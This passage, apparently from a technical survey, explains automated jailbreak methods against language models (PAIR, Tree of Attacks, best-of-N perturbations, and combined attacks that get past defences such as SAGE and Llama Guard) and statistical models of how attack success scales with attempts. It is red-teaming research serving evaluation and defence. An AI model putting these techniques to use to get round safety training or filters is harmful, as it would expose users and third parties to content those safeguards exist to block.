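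An attacker model that refuses to write attacks can distort a robustness test. *AMT-X* (2026) points out that when the attacker's own filters suppress its prompts, the result looks the same as when the target is robust. An evaluator has to read the attacker's output to tell whether a low success rate is due to the target's robustness or the attacker's refusals.

Removing the worked examples from the attacker's instructions reduced success from 93% to 76%, and the remaining jailbreaks tended to be more direct and less inventive. Removing the self-assessment reduced success only to 87%, a difference of six behaviours out of 100. The default version of PAIR varied by almost as much between runs, scoring 88% in the comparison of attacker models, so the experiment gives little evidence that the self-assessment helps.

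Two later papers suggest why it might not help much. In *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), asking an attacker model to plan before writing did not improve its prompts, but planning helped considerably once the researchers had fine-tuned the model on examples of it. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) separated diagnosing a failed attack from writing the next one. They found that the target was better at diagnosis than an outside critic, because it had access to its own observations, constraints and reasoning, but that a separate attacker wrote the better next attempt. PAIR's attacker model does both jobs and has to infer the reasons for a refusal from the text of the reply.

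The three styles differed widely in effectiveness. In Chao and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, PAIR found 82 jailbreaks with role-playing alone and 88 with all three styles together. Authority endorsement was typically the least effective.

### The original results

The 2024 revision of the paper reports results on the 100 behaviours of JailbreakBench, with Mixtral as the attacker model. An appendix adds results on 50 behaviours from AdvBench, with Vicuna as the attacker. The target models in both sets of results are all now obsolete.

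| Target model | Success on JailbreakBench | Average calls per success | Success on AdvBench subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 100% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 10% |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 13.7 | 6% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – | 6% |

The average number of calls includes only successful attacks. The 13.7 for Claude 1 is an average over three behaviours and leaves out the calls PAIR made on the other 97. The "twenty queries" in the paper's title better fits the AdvBench results, where the average was below 20 for five of the seven models.

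Chao and colleagues attribute PAIR's failures on Llama-2 and Claude to extensive safety training, and suggest that PAIR might need different instructions for such models. The researchers also kept each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. This helped Llama-2, whose prompt told it to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Vicuna's asked only for helpful, detailed and polite answers. Claude had no system prompt, so this difference can't explain the results for Claude.

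GCG did no better than PAIR on Llama-2 in the same tests, so PAIR's readable prose was not the only reason for its low success rate there. PAIR also succeeded twelve times as often on GPT-4 as on Llama-2-7B, even though GPT-4 was far more capable, so the resistant models were not simply too capable for Mixtral to jailbreak.

### Tree of Attacks

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), the best-known extension of PAIR, has the attacker model write four revisions of each prompt instead of one. An evaluator model discards any that have drifted off topic before they reach the target. In the pancake example, it would discard a prompt that asked only about the history of breakfast. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the replies, and the ten best prompts go forward to the next round, for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one revision per prompt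 and no discarding.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two attacks on the same AdvBench subset, using Vicuna as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge for both. The table shows some of their results, with the average number of calls to the target in brackets.

| Target model | PAIR | Tree of Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% (14.7) | 98% (11.8) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) |
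| GPT-4 | 60% (39.6) | 90% (28.8) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% (47.1) | 84% (22.5) |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40.3) | 94% (16.2) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) |

On the three GPT-4 models, Tree of Attacks succeeded more often than PAIR and made fewer calls. On Claude 3 Opus, it made about twice as many calls as PAIR, so the extra attempts may explain part of its advantage there. Neither attack had much success against Llama-2.

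The gain came mostly from branching. On GPT-4 Turbo, a version that wrote only one revision at a time succeeded on 48% of behaviours, close to PAIR's 44%, even though the researchers repeated it up to 40 times per behaviour. A version that branched but kept the off-topic prompts succeeded on 72% and made 55.4 calls on average, more than twice as many as the full method.

### Attackers weaker than their targets

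Mixtral was among the strongest open models when Chao and colleagues chose it, but the models that evaluators now want to test are far more capable. Panfilov and colleagues measured how much this capability gap matters, using more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They ran four attacks in which a language model writes the prompts, including PAIR and Tree of Attacks, on 50 behaviours from HarmBench. They first removed the attacker models' safety training so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. They measured general capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

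Attackers with higher exam scores succeeded more often, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and success fell rapidly once the target's score passed the attacker's. For the typical target, the researchers fitted the curve

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79,

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the range between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. An attacker with the same score as its target would then succeed on 31% of behaviours. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. According to the curve, it would break 68% of behaviours on a target that scored 40%, but only 5% on one that scored 85%. These figures already allow for many attempts and count the best of the four attacks.

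Four early Llama models, including Llama-2-7B, were much harder to break than their exam scores would predict, so Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the typical curve. They suspect safety training was the reason, since Llama-2 was also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the trend. PAIR's 4% success rate on Llama-2 therefore looks like the effect of unusually cautious training, which a stronger attacker model might not have overcome.

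An exam score measures skill at attacking only indirectly. Attack success correlated more closely with scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with scores in science and engineering, perhaps because persuasion draws on similar abilities. The researchers say the correlation doesn't establish a cause. On a related task, model size predicted success poorly. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well attackers could make Llama models give unfaithful answers, and the small Phi-3.5-mini beat every larger attacker, including one with 72 billion parameters.

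Reasoning models, which work through a problem in a hidden scratchpad before they reply, can be much stronger attackers. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four of them the same set of instructions and had each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 got a reply with the highest harm rating from at least one target on 90% of the requests. The figure was 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13% for Qwen3 235B, which often announced its tactics to the target and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

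The paper's headline figure of 97% counts a request as broken if any of the 36 pairings broke it, which allows up to 360 replies per request. Results varied widely between targets. Together, the four attackers drew replies with the highest rating on 2.9% of requests to Claude 4 Sonnet and 61% of requests to GPT-4o.

Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether reasoning was responsible by giving the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before replying. Four of the 900 replies it received (0.4%) got the highest rating, compared with 2.3% to 7.9% in the main experiment, depending on the category of request. This is good evidence that reasoning helps in long conversations, but the targets in this study could see the whole conversation, so the attackers could build up to a request gradually. PAIR's attacker has to fit everything into one message, so it may gain less from planning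 ahead.

There is also direct evidence that a modern attacker makes better use of repeated revision. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) had an internal OpenAI model without the usual refusal training try to make a target disobey its developer's instructions. For the same number of calls, repeatedly revising one attack succeeded more often than making independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of calls. This attacker also had resources that PAIR's lacks, including token probabilities and a terminal for editing its attacks, but the result is still a reason to retest PAIR's default of three rounds with a newer attacker model.

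Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker, GPT-Red, against a varied group of defending models that were being trained at the same time. It found successful prompt injections against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 and also worked on targets not used in its training. A model trained specifically to attack may be much more dangerous than would be expected from its exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues had listed this possibility as a limitation of their curve.

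Many evaluations still use small attacker models. In 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues ran PAIR with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, as the attacker and asked it for a new prompt without any written self-assessment. *OpenRT* (2026) found PAIR to be one of the more consistently successful attacks on a range of recent models. A PAIR score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states which model wrote the prompts and how many rounds it had.

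## Why does best-of-N succeed by repeating a request with random changes?

Much of PAIR's success seems to come from trying many different openings. Best-of-N relies entirely on trying many variations. It has no attacker model, so it creates them by randomly changing the form of the request.

### The loop

Every attempt starts from the original request. The software alters it at random, sends the result to the target model in a new conversation and passes the single reply to a judge. The attack ends at the first harmful reply or after N attempts.

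For text, the software randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation. The chatbot that refuses to give out pancake recipes might receive "hOw do I mkae PanCakes?" For models that read images, the software puts the request in a picture as text and varies the font, size, colour, position and background. For models that accept speech, it varies the speed, pitch and volume of a recording and adds background sounds.

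Unlike GCG and PAIR, best-of-N doesn't use the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones, so an attacker could send all N versions at once with the same chance of success.

### How often it works

Hughes and colleagues took their 159 requests from HarmBench and allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each. GPT-4o judged the replies. Even a judge that is rarely wrong will make some mistakes over so many attempts, so the researchers read every reply it flagged. They counted a reply as harmful if it gave information relevant to the request, even if incomplete.

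Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 attempts, it had already succeeded on 41% of the requests to Claude. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most resistant of the models tested, at 50%, even though the researchers had turned off an optional safety filter that Google provides.

With 7,200 attempts, the attack succeeded on 87% of requests sent to GPT-4o as text and 56% of those sent as pictures of text. It succeeded on 71% of spoken requests to the version of GPT-4o that holds voice conversations. The researchers had discovered the method while testing audio models. Single changes, such as speeding up a recording, had raised success rates by at most about five percentage points, so the researchers tried random combinations.

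Other teams have since got similar results with the same kinds of text changes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested the same number of HarmBench requests on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. With 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded on 93% of the requests according to one automated judge and 89% according to another. In an online discussion of the original paper, Hughes and colleagues reported a 69% success rate on o1-mini, an early reasoning model, after 3,000 attempts. The rate was close to 90% after the same number of attempts on GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before it answers.

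In a replication reported in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), best-of-N succeeded on 98% of behaviours with Llama-2-7B after 7,200 attempts, whereas PAIR had succeeded only 4% of the time with the same model. The result shows that an attacker could succeed far more often than PAIR's score suggested. It doesn't show that random misspellings are more effective than persuasion, because PAIR had at most 90 attempts and the two tests used different judges. The weakness isn't inevitable, since a training method proposed in the 2026 paper reduced best-of-N's success rate on Llama-2-7B to 14%.

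### Do the changes matter, or only the repetition?

Since models usually sample their replies, best-of-N might work simply because it asks so often, in which case the random changes would be unnecessary.

To check whether the changes help, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times unchanged. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, best-of-N with 500 attempts succeeded on 24% of requests, 3.5 times as many as repetition alone. The paper gives ratios of 22 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it probably swaps the two models, since its cost table lists their success rates in the opposite order. Either way, the changes raised the success rate at least 3.5-fold on all three models.

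The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. The main experiment used temperature 1, at which the model draws tokens according to its own probabilities. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. Repeating unchanged text requests at temperature 0 achieved almost nothing on most models. Random sampling helps best-of-N, but on most models the attack also works at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced its success rate on text by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

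Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) had independently reached a similar conclusion a month earlier in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*. They made 25 random variations of each of 450 harmful prompts and had the models always choose the most probable token. The best variations raised success rates by about 11 to 21 percentage points on safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models. This may understate the effect because, to reduce false positives, the researchers counted a prompt as a success only if the share of compliant replies reached a threshold, so a single compliant reply was not always enough. Changing characters throughout the request usually worked much better than inserting one random string, so a random suffix is a poor substitute for one that GCG has optimised.

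Repetition alone can still do much of the work on a weaker model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, in three ways:

| What the attacker sends | Behaviours broken, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The same request every time | 52 |
| A different paraphrase each time | 69 |
| Different random character changes each time | 89 |

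More than half of the behaviours needed no changes to the request. Reporting only the 89 would therefore suggest that Llama is very sensitive to odd spelling, when much of the figure reflects how often it answers plain requests. Still, misspelled prompts broke 20 more behaviours than a similar number of distinct paraphrases, so something about the unusual form seems to weaken refusals beyond the benefit of trying different prompts.

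How much repetition helps depends on the judge as well as the model. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated unchanged requests, they measured a success rate of 100% by searching the replies for refusal phrases but only 50% by using a language model as the judge. They leave open whether the extra successes from repeated sampling reveal harmful knowledge that the model usually withholds, or include incoherent replies that the judge wrongly accepts.

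### Why random changes raise the odds

Hughes and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the variety that the changes add to the input, combined with the randomness of the replies. Variety can't be the whole explanation, however. If each attempt uses a new variation and gets one reply, the chance of breaking a given request is

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N,

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over all the variations the software might produce. The same formula applies to repeating the plain request, with p as the plain request's own chance. Best-of-N can therefore do better on a request only if the changes raise the average. If they made some variations more effective and others less so, with the same average, the attacker would gain nothing.

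Random changes can raise the average success rate because the plain request's rate is so close to zero that a change can hardly lower it but can raise it a lot. Suppose that the plain request succeeds 0.1% of the time, and that 99 out of every 100 variations do no better, but the remaining one succeeds 40% of the time. The average is then about 0.5%, and nearly all of the increase comes from those rare variations. Over 500 attempts, the plain request has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, and best-of-N has a 92% chance.

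Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, measured how much of the chance in an attack's success comes from the variation of the request and how much from the reply. He made 100 variations of each request, collected 300 replies to each variation, and fitted a statistical model to the results on five open models. In most experiments he added random noise to the numbers that represent the tokens inside the model instead of changing characters, but a smaller test with character changes showed the same overall structure.

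Models with similar success rates could fail in very different ways. Biroli adjusted the noise to make the rates comparable, and his fitted values imply that an average attempt at a typical request succeeded about 5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B and 6% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma, even the best variation would succeed only about 7% of the time, so most variations were about equally good and the outcome depended mainly on chance differences between replies. On Llama, the best variation would succeed more than 60% of the time and most were nearly useless, so the outcome depended mainly on finding a good one. These rates overstate real harm because the automated judge flagged many harmless replies. Biroli's statistical model also predicted the results well with a stricter judge, which he tried only on two Qwen models.

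### Does a successful prompt work again?

The same reasoning explains why a prompt that has worked once often fails the next time. In the invented example, about four-fifths of successes come from the rare good variations, which work 40% of the time, and the rest are flukes. So a prompt that has worked once would work again about 32% of the time on average.

Hughes and colleagues tested this by sending each successful text prompt another 100 times. The paper gives several inconsistent overall averages, so the figures for individual models are a better guide. The table shows how often these prompts drew a harmful reply again, next to the attack's overall success rate.

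| Model | Success within 10,000 attempts | Repeat success at temperature 1 | Repeat success at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64% | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 14.9% | 15.0% |

A model can be harder to break overall and still have more repeatable jailbreaks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the attack better than GPT-4o, but the prompts that did break it were almost twice as likely to work again. At temperature 0, prompts tended to work either nearly every time or almost never. When a prompt almost never worked, the original harmful reply was probably an unlikely one that the model happened to sample.

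Audio jailbreaks were even less dependable. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, a successful recording worked again 15% of the time on average, but the median was only about 2%, so a few reliable recordings raised the average. Speeding up the speech by 10% before applying the same changes made success about ten times rarer. This sensitivity suggests that an attacker would gain little by trying to improve a successful recording step by step, as GCG does with a suffix.

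*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes best-of-N as part of a wider change in jailbreak research. Many early attacks, including GCG, searched for one prompt that would reliably break a model that always outputs the most probable token. More recent attacks try many prompts, each less reliable. This suits an attacker who needs only one harmful answer, but it is less useful to someone who wants a prompt to publish or reuse.

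### Is there a pattern in the changes that work?

Hughes and colleagues found little sign that particular changes work consistently. If some did, an attacker could reuse them instead of guessing, and a developer could train against them. The researchers showed the target models lists of successful and failed text prompts, and the models did not identify any meaningful difference. With audio, the researchers applied 480 random combinations of changes to every request, and no combination worked on more than 4% of the requests. By comparison, universal GCG suffixes worked on most new requests when tested on the model they were made for.

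The researchers also trained classifiers to predict whether an audio attempt would succeed. The classifiers used the settings of the changes and a numerical summary of the original recording. The best one scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

The model's internal activations do appear to contain a pattern that predicts how well an altered prompt will work. Biroli trained a linear predictor on the activations at the end of the altered prompt, before the model began its reply. On held-out data, the predictor explained 69% of the variation in how well different versions of a request worked. It explained nothing when given only the model's initial representation of the last token, and did best with activations from near the final layers. The altered prompt therefore largely determines how likely a harmful reply is, but this can be detected only after the model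 has processed the prompt. Someone with black-box access can't see these activations and has to keep guessing. A developer could in principle monitor them, although Biroli's evidence comes from small open models and mostly from artificial noise.

### Some requests are harder on every model

The pattern is much clearer for the requests themselves, as those that needed more attempts on one model tended to need more on others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the 159 requests by the number of attempts each needed, then compared the rankings between models using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Most pairs of models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeated runs on GPT-4o-mini, which differed only in their random changes and replies, scored 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from two different models often matched almost as closely as rankings from two runs on the same model.

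The version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers was an exception, scoring only 0.3 to 0.5 against the other models. The defence seems to have changed which requests were hard and made the model harder to break overall. The attack still succeeded on 52% of requests to this model.

The number of attempts needed for the same request could differ between models by several orders of magnitude. But the same requests tend to be hard across models, so a list with more easy requests would make almost every model look weaker.

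### Combining random changes with other attacks

Best-of-N doesn't change the wording of the request, so an attacker can easily combine it with a method that does. Hughes and colleagues placed an optimised passage before each request and applied random changes to the whole prompt. For most models, they wrote the passage with a version of PAIR. This didn't work on Claude, so they instead used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the start of the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

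Combining best-of-N with the many-shot passage greatly reduced the number of attempts needed. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the passage alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests, and best-of-N alone succeeded on 74% after 6,000 attempts. Together they reached 74% in fewer than 300 attempts and 89% after 6,000.

Zhang and colleagues found that combining attacks can matter even more against a defence. They tested SAGE, which wraps each request in an instruction to assess whether the request is harmful before answering. Without SAGE, 100 attempts with character changes succeeded on 89% of behaviours for Llama 3.1 8B, 92% for Qwen2.5 7B and 62% for Gemma 2 9B. With SAGE, they succeeded on 3% for Llama and none for the other two models. Repeating the unchanged request against the defended Llama succeeded on 7%, so the character changes did not help there.

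The researchers then kept the repetition but presented each request as a programming task for the model to complete. A single attempt of this kind succeeded against SAGE less than 5% of the time on every model. A hundred attempts succeeded on 67% of behaviours with Llama, 22% with Qwen and 15% with Gemma. Many of these replies were vague, and when the researchers required specific, usable details, the figures fell to 24%, 8% and 1%. Even so, SAGE had stopped each attack separately but failed on many behaviours when the two were combined.

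Every attempt used the same programming prompt, so all the variety came from the model's sampling. The researchers repeated the test at temperature 0 to see how much this mattered. The number of behaviours broken on Llama fell from 96 to 83 without SAGE, and from 59 to 16 with it. (The 59 is lower than the earlier 67 because the researchers had corrected an error in the programming prompt between the two tests.) SAGE has the model assess the request and answer it in one reply, so sampling also affects the assessment. An attacker who asks again gets a new assessment along with a new answer, and needs only one in which the model decides to go ahead.

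Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that screens requests before the model sees them, was weakest against paraphrases. When it protected Llama 3.1 8B, the plain request succeeded on 5 of 100 behaviours, character changes on 16 and paraphrases on 52. Paraphrases had been less effective than misspellings on the unprotected model, so the best kind of variation depends on the defence. The four models in the study all date from 2024, so the results don't show how much random misspelling would add against the strongest models of 2026.

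## How does success grow with the number of attempts?

The same attack on the same model can score 5% or 80%, depending on how many attempts the evaluator allows. How quickly the score rises depends on how much the behaviours differ in difficulty. The formula already given for a single request, 1 − (1 − p)^N, becomes an attack success rate when averaged over the list:

ASR@N = average over behaviours of [1 − (1 − p)^N],

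where each behaviour has its own p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. In the invented list below, half of the behaviours have a p of 0.1 and the other half a p of 0.001. The last column shows a list with almost the same average, in which every behaviour has a p of 0.05.

| Attempts | Easy half | Hard half | Whole list | Uniform list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
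| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

After one attempt, the two lists have the same success rate. On the uneven list, the attack breaks almost all of the easy half within 50 attempts, and almost every later success comes from behaviours that are 100 times harder. For a given average p, differences between behaviours can only lower the success rate after several attempts. An evaluator therefore can't work out the rest of the curve from the average chance per attempt alone.

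Some developers now publish both the success rate per attempt and the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for tests with Shade, an automated attack that explores many unproductive paths as it searches. In areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still break most scenarios. In biology and chemistry, it could break fewer than half.

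The formula assumes that attempts don't influence one another, which is true of best-of-N but not of every attack. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a p of 1% gives about a 60% chance of success within 90 attempts, PAIR's usual limit, but they warn that adaptive attacks may not follow this pattern. In PAIR, p can change from one round of a stream to the next. The formula can still apply to whole streams if p is the chance that a stream succeeds.

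### Working out the curve from completed attempts

Evaluators don't know p, and have to estimate it from the number of successes. If 2 out of 100 attempts at a behaviour succeeded, they could put p = 0.02 into the formula and get an 18.3% chance of success within ten attempts. This shortcut gives results that are too low on average. A better method is to calculate what share of all possible sets of ten, drawn from the 100 completed attempts, would contain a success. For m attempts with k successes, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

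1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With m = 100, k = 2 and n = 10, this is 1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or 19%. The average over all behaviours is the estimate of ASR@10. Feng and colleagues trace the method to work by Chen and colleagues (2021) on how often a model solves a programming problem when it has several tries.

To use this estimator, the evaluator has to continue after the first success, since otherwise k is unknown. The attempts must also differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues discovered that in an early version of their experiment, 100 attempts with a fixed prompt at temperature 0 were one attempt repeated 100 times. They recommend counting the distinct replies.

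The estimator also can't give a success rate for more attempts than were made. To predict ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts, researchers have to assume something about how the curve continues.

### The power law

Hughes and colleagues found that their best-of-N results fitted a simple curve on many models:

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b),

where the logarithm is natural and a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes of the graph are logarithmic. If a is 3 and b is 0.3, the success rate after one attempt is e^(−3), or 5%. Every tenfold increase in attempts then halves −log(ASR), which is the same as taking the square root of the success rate. It rises to 22% after 10 attempts, 47% after 100, 69% after 1,000 and 83% after 10,000. In the actual results, b was similar for many models, while a varied a lot.

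The researchers used the curve to forecast the success rate after 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000. For text, the forecasts missed by 4.4 percentage points on average. Forecasts for 7,200 attempts missed by 6.3 points with images and 2.5 with speech. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that the attack eventually broke most often. On GPT-4o, the success rate seemed to rise slightly faster than a power law.

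The reason a power law fits is not obvious. If each attempt at a behaviour succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and confirmed that individual behaviours followed exponential curves, while the power law appeared only in the average across behaviours.

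Schaeffer and colleagues explain that a list can contain a long tail of very hard behaviours. After N attempts, the attack has probably broken most behaviours whose p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is well above 1/N, so mainly harder ones remain. The average follows a power law if the share of behaviours with p below a small threshold is proportional to that threshold raised to the power b. With b = 0.3, making the threshold ten times smaller only halves this share, so the attack always has harder behaviours left to break. They proved that such a tail produces a power law and, under mild conditions, that a power law requires such a tail.

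This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law would predict. Best-of-N could break every behaviour on that model within the attempts allowed, so there was no tail of very hard behaviours to slow the rise.

### The Beta model

Feng and colleagues begin with the differences between behaviours and derive the curve from them. They assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and an average of α / (α + β). When α is small, many behaviours have a p close to zero. Averaging over this distribution gives

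ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B is the Beta function, which statistical software can calculate. With α = 1 and β = 99, the formula simplifies to N / (N + 99). The success rate is then 1% after one attempt, 50% after 99 and 99% after 9,801. If every behaviour had a p of exactly 1%, the attack would reach 99% after only 459 attempts.

When N is large, the unbroken share of the list, 1 − ASR@N, is roughly proportional to N^(−α). This is nearly the same power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted, because −log(ASR) is close to 1 − ASR when the success rate is high. To make a forecast, Feng and colleagues estimate α from n attempts per behaviour and then use

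1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α.

If 100 attempts leave 30% of behaviours unbroken and α is 0.37, then 1,000 attempts should leave about 13%.

The researchers tested this with three attacks, two target models and two judges, making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench behaviours. They used a random 100 attempts per behaviour to forecast ASR@1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that uses each behaviour's observed success rate as its p. The simpler method does badly because it treats a behaviour with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and Jailbreak-R1 is one trained to write readable jailbreaks.

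| Attack | Measured ASR@1,000 | Simple forecast | Beta forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Best-of-N text changes | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

ADV-LLM did better than the random text changes with a single attempt but had fallen behind by the 15th, because additional attempts helped it less. Its fitted α was 0.16, which means that ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share by less than a third. With the text changes' α of 0.37, the same increase reduces the unbroken share by more than half. A ranking of attacks based on one attempt may therefore be wrong for an attacker who can make many.

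The model can also estimate how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per behaviour, Feng and colleagues predicted that the text changes would succeed on 95% of behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B after 466 attempts. The measured number was 484.

An evaluator with a fixed number of attempts can usually estimate α more precisely by spreading them over many behaviours. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, the most precise estimates came from making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 behaviours. HarmBench has only 159 behaviours, so the researchers recommend using all of them and making more attempts at each.

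The fitted α and β describe a particular combination of attack, target, judge and list of behaviours, and a different list could give different values. The Beta distribution passed statistical tests of fit for nine of the twelve combinations. The other three tended to have too many behaviours on which the attack almost always or almost never succeeded for a Beta distribution to fit. When the forecasts were wrong, they were more often too low than too high.

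### Behaviours that may never break

Under the power law and the Beta model, the success rate always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that best-of-N may eventually succeed on any request. But if p were exactly zero for some behaviours, the success rate would stay below 100%.

When a model samples its output at random, an attack's chance of success on each attempt is unlikely to be exactly zero, because the model gives every token some probability, however small. The chance can be zero if a filter blocks every form of the request that the attack can produce, or if the software prevents the model from choosing certain tokens. At temperature 0, repeating a refused prompt unchanged should also produce the same refusal every time.

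Feng and colleagues describe an extension for such cases, known as a zero-inflated model. A share π of the behaviours has a p of zero, and the rest follow a Beta distribution:

ASR@N = (1 − π) × [1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)].

If π is 20%, the success rate cannot exceed 80%. With α = 1 and β = 99 for the remaining behaviours, the success rate after 99 attempts is 40%, compared with 50% if π were zero.

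It is very hard to tell from test results whether a behaviour's p is zero or just tiny. If 100 attempts all fail, p could still be as high as 3% (at the usual 95% confidence level), and after 10,000 failures it could still be 0.03%. If p is one in a million, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail, but a million attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

A curve can also level off because of how the researchers ran the test. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a behaviour when the judge flagged a reply as harmful, and did not resume if a person later decided that the reply was harmless. This made the attack's success rate appear to reach a limit on some models.

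Zhang and colleagues fitted a zero-inflated Beta model to their results for SAGE, the defence that has a model assess a request before answering it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted model gave a success rate of 55% after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 67%. The attack elicited some behaviours on almost every attempt and many others only rarely, which a single Beta distribution could not capture. Because the fitted model did not match even the data used to fit it, the researchers drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts. They used a simpler fitting method than Feng and colleagues, which may have contributed to the error.

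### Does growth become exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack changes the shape of the curve. They repeatedly sampled replies from Llama and OLMo models, with and without jailbreak text from GCG or from another attack called AutoDAN. Without the added text, the unbroken share fell slowly, as a power law. With it, the unbroken share could fall much faster, according to

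1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN),

where C, ν and μ are constants. The exponential part has little effect at first but eventually dominates. With μ = 0.001, it multiplies the unbroken share by 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000.

The researchers proved that μ depends on the safest prompts. If some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the curve remains a power law. If the attack gives even the safest prompt some minimum chance of a harmful reply, μ is positive and growth becomes exponential. In their experiments, the power law still held for a stronger GPT model under attack, but the curve for Llama 3.2 3B departed substantially from it.

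Biroli proposes instead that the exponential growth comes from the limited size of the test set. Any finite list has a hardest behaviour. Once an attack has broken nearly all the others, the unbroken share depends on that behaviour alone and so falls exponentially. The unbroken share of the invented list at the start of this section also falls exponentially once only the hard half is left.

To check this, Biroli calculated the curve for random subsets of his 400 requests. Each subset followed the curve predicted for an unlimited list until its hardest request dominated, which happened later in larger subsets. On Qwen2.5-3B, the full list reached this point after about 100 attempts with a lenient judge, but had not reached it after 10,000 with a stricter one. This was partly because many of the lenient judge's apparent jailbreaks were false alarms, especially on the hardest requests. With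 enough attempts, a steady rate of false alarms will make any request look jailbroken.

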